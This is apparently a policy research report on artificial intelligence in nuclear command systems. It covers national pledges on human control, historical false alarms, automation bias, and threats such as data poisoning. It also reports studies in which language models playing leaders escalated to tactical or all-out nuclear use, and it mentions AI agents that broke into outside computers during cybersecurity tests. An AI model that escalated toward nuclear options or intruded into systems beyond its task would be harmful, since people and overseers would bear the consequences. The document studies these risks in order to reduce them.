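Chinese official documents set out principles but give few details of how command works. According to a report that Saalman cites, only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, can order nuclear use, and the order would probably go straight to the missile units. Much of the evidence of China's work on AI comes from contracts and research. In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began using deep learning to recognise targets in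 data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on software that predicts the path of hypersonic gliders, and in 2020 a military unit reportedly ordered an AI platform to warn of cyber threats.

The evidence for AI inside Chinese missiles and bombers is weaker. Saalman's summary lists the DF-26 missile as AI-enabled, but in her detailed discussion she says only that AI would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. She is also cautious about the H-6N and H-20 bombers, which "may have some level of AI inclusion". These examples show where AI would be useful to China, but they don't confirm that it has been deployed.

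India's official publications rarely connect AI with nuclear weapons. A defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare in 2018 without giving specifics, and the ministry's 2022 catalogue of military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman found signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles, including the Agni series, and in a management system for future warships, but neither use is evidence of AI in nuclear command. Under rules India published in 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Indian envoys to the UN declined to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman.

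Russia's best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter. According to most published accounts, the Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Once activated in a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow, and then allow officers in a bunker to launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. The system is semi-automatic because officers launch the rockets, and no public evidence shows that it uses machine learning.

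Russia is also developing weapons that need to operate by themselves for long periods. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) accused Russia of testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, while UN disarmament meetings were taking place that October. Poseidon has no crew and is designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so it would have to steer itself for much of the way, but Russia has not disclosed how it would do so.

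Little is public about British and French nuclear programmes. Saltini thinks all five nuclear-weapon States are considering AI for functions that directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions, but she acknowledges that official documents are scarce and that some of this is informed guesswork. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States announced that their P-8 patrol aircraft would use shared AI algorithms to process data from sonar buoys. These aircraft belong to conventional forces, but they hunt submarines, including those that may carry nuclear missiles. The Rafale fighter carries part of France's nuclear deterrent. Saalman reports that India's version uses AI from the French company Thales, but that does not establish that AI has any part in the French nuclear mission.

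There is even less on record for Pakistan. Its air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020, but this is weak evidence about the nuclear forces, which answer to a National Command Authority headed by the prime minister. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on controlling them. Its armed forces have used AI to help select targets for conventional strikes in Gaza.

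North Korea has gone furthest in writing automatic retaliation into law. Its 2022 nuclear forces law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system. The law does not say that a machine would launch the weapons, and Kim Jong Un could arrange such a strike by giving officers orders in advance.

### The pledges in date order

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI.

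France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the August 2022 NPT review conference. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, kept most of this wording but called for a human "in the loop" and specified that the decisions were those "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

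In April and May 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills to prohibit federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass them. In the defence authorization act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, it instead adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Such a statement sets out what Congress expects of the Pentagon but is much weaker than a ban on spending.

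President Biden's administration also put the rule into its instructions to national security agencies. A framework issued in October 2024 forbade them to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions.

In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States would welcome a declaration like its own from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI that month but issued no joint statement. Saalman reports that the Americans wanted to discuss managing competition responsibly, while China wanted relief from limits on technology transfers.

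Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI and develop it prudently. China had never before officially accepted a principle of human control specific to nuclear weapons. The affirmation appeared in accounts of the leaders' meeting, with no definition of control and no follow-up procedure.

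Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 raised doubts about whether the American pledge would last. He promptly revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but this did not change the rules for American command systems, because the nuclear parts of the order dealt with the risk that AI might help someone build or acquire a weapon. The administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so Saalman considers it unclear whether the 2022 wording still applies, though she notes that nobody had explicitly overturned it.

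Two later statements are evidence of continuity. Cotton repeated the 2022 wording to the Senate in March 2025. On 31 October, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), on behalf of all three Western nuclear-weapon States, restated their "long-standing commitment" in almost the same words as the working paper. The French statement is the better evidence, because through it the Trump administration made the promise to other governments. The administration has also pushed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered a department-wide effort to do this and told officials to seek contracts that allow any lawful use of the models they buy.

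In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to more general language, calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control and for people to take ultimate responsibility. It had used similar words at the UN in 2021, when it added that people must be able to suspend such systems at any time. Saalman takes the shift as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. Returning to general language does not amount to withdrawing the 2024 affirmation, since a government can hold both a general position on weapons and a specific one on nuclear decisions.

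The same month, India (2025) said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" when it explained why it had abstained on the General Assembly's resolution about AI in nuclear command. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated this at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026 (Ballawar, 2026). News On AIR (2026), the Indian public broadcaster's news service, reported that Misri also described a national framework for judging whether military AI is reliable, safe and transparent.

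India's statement to the First Committee on 19 October 2026 continued an existing policy. Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who delivered it, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times (2026) described this as a call for a "human-in-the-loop", but that phrase does not appear in the words it quotes from him. According to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*, Tewari also said that India was ready to turn its promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and not to use them against states without them, into multilateral legal arrangements, but this offer did not cover AI.

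Saltini found no comparable Russian statement as of February 2025, but she reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should and will remain central. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

Pakistan has spoken about military AI in general. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that applications of AI without meaningful human control should be prohibited. A month later, its diplomats explained their votes on many nuclear resolutions but did not mention the one on AI, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

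### What each wording covers

The UN General Assembly took note of both main formulas in the preamble to resolution 80/23, but they differ substantially. In Blair's timetable of an American launch under attack, the president deliberates and chooses an option between about minute 10 and minute 17, and the US–China wording applies to that choice. By then, warning teams have reported how confident they are in the alarm, and the STRATCOM commander has presented the options. If software did both jobs unsupervised and the president then made the choice, the United States and China could still claim to have kept their word. The three Western states could hardly reconcile this with their formula, because a confidence rating clearly informs the decision.

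| Pledge | Warning and assessment | Preparing options | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Sending and carrying out the order | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 and 2025 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Not mentioned separately |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Yes |
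| China and US, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| China, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned | Probably, for the weapons themselves | Unclear |
| India, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The US–China wording could be read more broadly, to cover warning and assessment as well. If human control means that people understand and direct what a system does, a president who had no way to question the software's output would not really control the decision. But the two leaders did not define human control, and Saalman finds that China's understanding of the term remains unclear.

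The Western formula also lets each government decide for itself which actions are "critical". A duty team's report of high confidence would surely qualify, but an intelligence summary that a language model drafted two days earlier, the kind of case that worries Shanahan, might not. "Involvement" is a loose term too. The Nuclear Posture Review is stricter because it calls for a human in the loop, which means the system has to wait for someone's approval.

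India's wording changed slightly, from "would be taken by humans" in 2025 to "should be taken by humans" in 2026. The earlier wording describes what India itself will do, while the later one states a principle for every nuclear-armed state. This makes the later wording more useful to governments seeking a common standard but somewhat weaker as a promise about India's own conduct. The change may only reflect a different drafter. Both versions cover only the decision itself, leaving India free to use AI in warning or in preparing options.

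None of these formulas clearly covers conventional operations that could provoke nuclear use, such as an attack on a satellite that carries both ordinary and nuclear communications. American policy holds such operations to a different standard, set by a Pentagon directive of January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who helped draft the directive, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which would wrongly suggest that someone supervises a weapon all the way to its target. A State Department advisory board went further that October, urging the government to resist the phrase "human control" for the same reason. The objection makes sense for a guided missile already in flight. But it also means that an American commander attacking a target with both conventional and nuclear roles works under the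 looser standard, even though the consequences could be nuclear.

China's phrase "relevant weapons systems" might cover some of these conventional attacks, which could make it broader than the 2024 affirmation in that respect. But China has not specified which systems are relevant, and the phrase may not cover warning radars or planning programs, which are not weapons in the ordinary sense.

### Why nuclear-armed states resist going further

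France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine countries that voted against resolution 80/23, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In a joint explanation with the United Kingdom and the United States, France gave only one reason, that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then restated the three governments' existing pledge. This implies that they consider their present policy adequate. India abstained on similar grounds, arguing that AI might improve nuclear command, that states do not yet share an understanding of the main concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

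Switzerland shared several of these objections. Its delegate said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and did not address what human control means specifically for nuclear weapons. Switzerland still voted in favour, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico had stressed that the resolution it proposed created no new process and had no budget implications. Egypt's delegate said the nuclear-weapon States had chosen "to turn their back" on a genuine attempt at compromise. The Western states can answer that they had already made a detailed promise and that voting for a flawed text would not make anyone safer, but governments that have made no such promise would find that answer harder to give.

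Ballawar, a former official in India's foreign ministry, offers another explanation for India's abstention. He argues that India distrusts rules that do not account for nuclear-armed states outside the NPT and could impose unequal obligations. This fits India's long-standing view of disarmament treaties, but India did not give this reason when it explained its vote.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A government that described exactly where software enters its warning system would help an adversary deceive or disable it. Saltini points out that most information about nuclear command is classified and that arrangements differ between countries, so outsiders understand them only approximately. The need for secrecy is a strong argument against publishing system designs, but a much weaker one against publishing rules on who must approve what. The United States has for years disclosed the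 sequence of roles in a launch decision without revealing its codes or software.

Governments have reason to doubt one another's promises about human control, because such promises are hard to verify. Saltini writes that even if all five nuclear-weapon States declared that people would have the final say, there would be no simple way to confirm it. A state that restrained itself might face a rival that had only claimed to do so. Yet nuclear-armed states already rely on promises that others cannot fully check. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Western three emphasise their voluntary halt to producing fissile material for weapons. India declined to endorse such halts because they are voluntary, reversible and impossible to verify, which is equally true of the pledge on AI and human decisions that it made in the same statement.

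Fear of falling behind probably matters most. According to Saltini, if one nuclear-weapon State adopts AI, others may feel pressure to match it or find a way to counter it. Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that better American reconnaissance was increasing Chinese and Russian concern that the United States could track their mobile missile launchers and threaten their ability to retaliate. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a similar worry about American submarines, warning that AI and better sensors could make them easier to find, and suggested considering road-mobile missiles as a supplement. India's Observer Research Foundation, in its commentary *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), also lists rivalry among the factors that limit what the UN resolution can achieve.

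A promise that people will make the final decision does little to limit this competition. States can keep it and still use AI for faster detection, better tracking and automated planning, the improvements military planners most want. That helps explain why the United States and China could agree on it despite their rivalry. Requiring human control over everything that informs the decision would be more restrictive, because checking a machine's assessment takes time that commanders hope AI will save. The United States has accepted that restriction on paper. In his testimony, Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop and described a plan to accelerate decision-making, but he did not explain what STRATCOM would do if the two conflicted.

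## How could AI in these systems raise or lower the risk of nuclear use?

AI could lower the risk of nuclear use by helping warning staff detect attacks earlier, catch false alarms and give leaders more time to think. It could also raise the risk by making errors that nobody notices, speeding up crises or helping one side find the forces another needs to retaliate. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, call the discussion "largely speculative" because AI models are hard to predict and command systems are secret. The evidence comes from past false alarms, probability theory, and experiments with people and language models, none of which tested a working nuclear command system.

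### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that the sensors had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

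According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so someone has to look beyond the data to recognise the exercise. But much depends on where in the chain engineers put the AI. The argument is strongest if the AI receives the same feed as the screens. The tape did not affect the sensors, so a program connected directly to them could have detected that they disagreed with the screens.

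On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although ground radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later explained that he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the error. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning against relying on immature or poorly tested automation.

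Petrov expected a nuclear war to start with a large strike, an assumption that did not come from the satellite data. Engineers could write a similar rule into software, but it would fail if an opponent opened with a small strike. Petrov could have been wrong for the same reason, and he later admitted that he had been far from certain.

### What an alarm is worth

Attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. Bayes' rule combines the prior chance of an event with the strength of new evidence, and gives the chance that an alarm is real:

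(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Ten million such periods would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

The statistical case for dual phenomenology is that an alarm from two equally accurate sensors is much more likely to be real than an alarm from one, provided the sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would give a false alarm together in only about ten periods. About 91% of the double alarms (98 of 108) would therefore be real.

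Now suppose both feeds pass through one AI model before anyone sees them. The sensors still work on different physical principles, but a fault in the model can affect both. If the two feeds always fail together, the second alarm adds no information and the chance of a real attack falls back to about 1%. Even a small overlap does much of the damage:

| How often a false alarm in one feed also appears in the other | Chance that a double alarm is real |
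|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% (the feeds fail together) | 1% |

In every row, officials would see the same two confirmations. To tell which row described their situation, they would need to know how the software had processed the data.

The prior chance of attack matters just as much. If leaders in a severe crisis put it at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would imply a 91% chance that the attack was real. Their estimate would come partly from intelligence assessments, which a language model might have helped draft. An assessment that exaggerated the danger could make a false alarm much more convincing, even if the sensors and their software had not changed.

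### How AI could improve warning

The most direct benefit of AI is earlier detection. Software that picks out a faint signal sooner gives staff more time to check it before they have to report. Su and colleagues note that AI could also process large volumes of live data much faster than existing methods, giving decision-makers longer to respond. The gain could be greatest against aircraft and cruise missiles, which fly low and are hard to distinguish from other traffic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists combining regional sensor data on such attacks as a possible use of AI.

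For ballistic missiles, physics limits how much time AI can save. Blair's timetable allots three minutes to the warning teams. If software cut that to one, the president might gain two minutes to deliberate. But radar cannot confirm an attack until the missiles rise above its horizon, and software cannot make that happen sooner.

AI could also check each reported launch against information that a watch officer has no time to consult, such as announced space launches, the angle of the sun, exercise schedules and maintenance records. Such a check might have exposed the training tape in 1979. In the invented example, if a check cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and missed no additional attacks, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. The check would have to be independent, because a second copy of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

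Machines can also correct human error under stress. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Software might similarly help a warning officer who wrongly believed an attack was under way, but only if the officer accepted its output.

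Some of the least risky uses are in maintenance, because technicians have time to inspect a part before acting on the software's advice. AI can predict when a part is about to fail, so that crews can replace it in time. This matters for warning systems as well as missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD generated false reports of incoming missiles.

### How AI could make warning less reliable

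No country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers cannot train a model on real examples. Many recordings of missile tests and space launches exist, and these can teach a model what a rocket plume looks like. For attacks, developers must use simulations, and the model may learn quirks of the simulations that a real attack would not have. When satellites record something unfamiliar, such as an unusual reflection or a new type of rocket, the model may assign it to a known category with unjustified confidence. If the warning team passes on that confidence, officials could wake the president because of a classification error.

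Su and colleagues argue that the lack of data on nuclear crises also pushes developers towards large language models. This is doubtful for radar and satellite warning, where language models are not the natural tool. It is plausible for advice to leaders, because most of what is known about past crises is in written accounts. Those accounts cover only a handful of cases, and no crisis between nuclear-armed states in them ended in nuclear use.

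A model can also fail to recognise a real attack. Su and colleagues point out that governments may adopt AI sooner and more widely because they fear missing a fast or stealthy strike. A government with this fear will probably set its software to report an attack on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms.

Saltini and Pan trace such an error step by step with an event tree, a method engineers use to estimate accident risks at nuclear power plants. The tree starts when a model reports a threat that does not exist. Automatic backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false threat passes up the chain of command and staff prepare strike recommendations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each safeguard misses one error in a hundred. If they work independently, one false threat in 10,000 gets through. If the operators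 use the same model to check its own output, nearly one in a hundred could get through.

An adversary could cause such errors deliberately. It might corrupt training data to teach a model to overlook a certain type of missile, break into a network and insert false tracks, or fool the sensors with decoys. AI makes the damage harder to find because its models are hard to inspect. Even a suspected intrusion could be dangerous, since commanders who lost confidence in their warning data might suspect that an attack was about to follow. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests (METR, August 2026; Anadolu Agency, July 2026), though neither report concerned a military command system.

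If AI helps one country find targets and strike faster, its opponent has to expect less warning. The opponent may then automate more of its response or prepare to launch earlier, which leaves the first country with less time too. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an opinion article for the Arms Control Association, adds that commanders under pressure may receive a machine-generated list of options that leaves out more creative ones. The list might omit a diplomatic pause or a private message to the opponent, for example.

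After Indian cruise missiles hit Pakistani bases in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its response. But the time was short because of distance and missile speed, and AI could either ease the shortage or make it worse. If software identified the missile in five seconds, leaders could use the remaining time to consult one another, or commanders could retaliate sooner.

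### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human checks protect against these errors only if people are willing to overrule the software. Kahn and her co-authors tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After their first answer, cadets usually received a recommendation, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

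In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a misleading claim about testing could do real harm.

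Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers count 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

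The result suggests that training may help, though the study did not test training directly. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, were better at the task from the start, and took the survey three years later. They were also students in a voluntary exercise with nothing at stake except a small course bonus, whereas officers on a night shift at a warning centre work under very different conditions.

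The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no alert. In missile warning, that would mean overlooking a real attack because the software reported nothing. Earlier research cited in the study found that people make more of these automation errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a particular problem for nuclear warning, because operators get little practice in doubting a system that correctly reports "no attack" every day for twenty years.

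Automation bias can come from a military organisation as well as from an individual operator. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Better training for officers would not solve this problem, because officers who trusted the algorithm too much would be following orders.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

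Researchers have tested language models' advice by having them play national leaders or recommend a course of action. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Fujimoto and Benz recount that all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now obsolete, but the study set the pattern for later work.

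Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could reduce this tendency. They ran a version of the same game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated each condition ten times. Actions scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and separately added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

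| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A short summary of research on escalation had a much smaller effect, a reduction of 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, there were no nuclear actions, though the countries still escalated somewhat over the two weeks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

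The result shows only that a careful user can make one model much less aggressive in one game. If a sentence or two can halve the escalation score, a different sentence might raise it, and a commander who wanted forceful options could ask for them. The score also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that surrendered immediately would have scored very well.

More recent models behaved aggressively in a game that gave them an opponent to beat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.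 The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, testing the model only without deadlines would have given a misleading impression of how it behaves under them.

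Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser action, and a rule that simulated accidents replaced it with the most extreme one. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. The game also had winners and losers, which probably encouraged escalation, whereas a real leader can treat an unsatisfying compromise as a success.

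The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the threat. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

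In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these recommended only a threat, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

The models often changed their answers when a prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

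The share of nuclear recommendations depended heavily on the country in the scenario. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Sentences that stressed a threat to national survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the share by four to eight percentage points in three models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because North Korea's leaders might in fact be more willing to make nuclear threats. Their benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the difference is a bias.

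GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but in the benchmark hardly any answers from any model recommended nuclear use. The results are not directly comparable, because a game has many turns and each benchmark answer stands alone. But having an opponent, a memory of earlier moves and a need to win probably all make a model more likely to escalate. A test made up of separate questions could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

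The language in which a model is used can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models on a scenario in which their side was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet never recommended a nuclear launch when it reasoned in French or Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 13% of runs in Japanese. In the other runs, it justified not launching in terms of military necessity and did not mention victims. Jensen and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that some models recommend a strike far more often in English. Staff in Tokyo and Washington could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

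These studies can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice and that small changes to a question alter that advice, but they can't show how often a real command system would fail. A military system would combine a model with classified data, standing instructions and other software, and several people would review its output before a leader saw it. Those people might filter out bad advice, or they might defer to it. Comparisons with human decisions would help, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that such comparisons are still scarce for realistic simulations. Until researchers test complete systems with their operators, the results are better evidence against trusting a single answer from a model than for any particular level of nuclear risk.

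### Strikes and surveillance outside nuclear command

AI could also raise nuclear risk through conventional strikes because of entanglement. Suppose targeting software recommends striking an air base because aircraft there threaten friendly troops. The software lacks information about a nearby nuclear command post or doesn't take it into account, and a commander short of time approves the strike. The other side sees an attack on its ability to control its nuclear weapons. It may conclude that the rest of its nuclear forces will be attacked next, and put them on alert or use them.

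Part of this sequence occurred in May 2025, when an Indian strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the centres from which Pakistan commands its nuclear forces. Kimball cites the strike as an example of the danger of AI-aided attacks. Su and colleagues say that the BrahMos missiles India used had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is an article from a Pakistani research institute. The location of the base and the uncertainty about the warheads would have been just as alarming with older guidance. The two governments agreed a ceasefire within days, without using nuclear weapons. AI might have reduced the danger if planners had used it to flag targets near nuclear sites, though only for sites they knew about.

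Better tracking of nuclear forces may be the more lasting danger. Chinese and American analysts already worry that AI could expose the mobile launchers and submarines their countries need for retaliation. In a crisis, an opponent that had found enough of them might consider striking first, and the country being tracked might use its weapons before it lost them. A British House of Lords committee warned in 2023 that AI could make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

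Finding some of the weapons is much easier than finding all of them at once. In another invented example, a country has 20 mobile launchers and its opponent has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the opponent would locate all 20 only about 12% of the time, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But the chances might not be independent. A model that learned to recognise one type of camouflage could expose every launcher that used it, and a new type of decoy could defeat the model everywhere.

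Good tracking can also calm a crisis. A government that can see its opponent's launchers still in their garrisons has less reason to believe a report of an imminent attack. The same images can serve either purpose, and the opponent cannot reliably tell which one the government intends.

Governments therefore tend to prepare for the worst. Two common responses, according to Su and colleagues, are to build more varied forces and to prepare to launch under attack. Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads each, partly because India's missile defences have improved. A retired Chinese missile officer wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues find no direct link between AI and current preparations to launch under attack, but the fear of better tracking gives governments another reason to make them. A country that adopts such a policy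 to protect its missiles becomes more dependent on its warning systems, and a false alarm could lead it to launch.

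## What would an international standard have to say?

An international standard would have to cover the warnings, assessments and options that lead to a launch decision, as well as the decision itself. If it only required a human in the loop, a president could comply by approving an option that software had prepared, in response to a warning that software had rated. Some of this work may already be moving to machines. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to interpret large streams of data. It is unclear from the quotation whether those data include missile warnings.

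Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold anyone accountable. A usable standard needs duties specific enough that an officer or an auditor can tell when someone has broken one.

### What counts as human control

Governments have argued about human control mostly in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. They discuss both a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, and a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that acts by itself unless the human stops it. In October 2025, Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that governments had not made clear which of these they meant by "human control", or whether they meant something else. In missile warning, the difference could determine whether a false alarm reaches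 a president. An officer in the loop would have to approve the alarm before it went out, while an officer on the loop would have to notice the mistake in time to stop it.

A 2024 report by the UN secretary-general, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what states in those talks think an operator needs. Operators must know enough about the system and the situation to comply with international law, and be able to exercise judgement, restrict the system's tasks and targets, limit where and how long it operates, change its mission and switch it off. The list suits a weapon better than a warning system. An operator can end the danger from a drone by switching it off, but a government that switches off its warning software in a crisis may be unable to see an attack.

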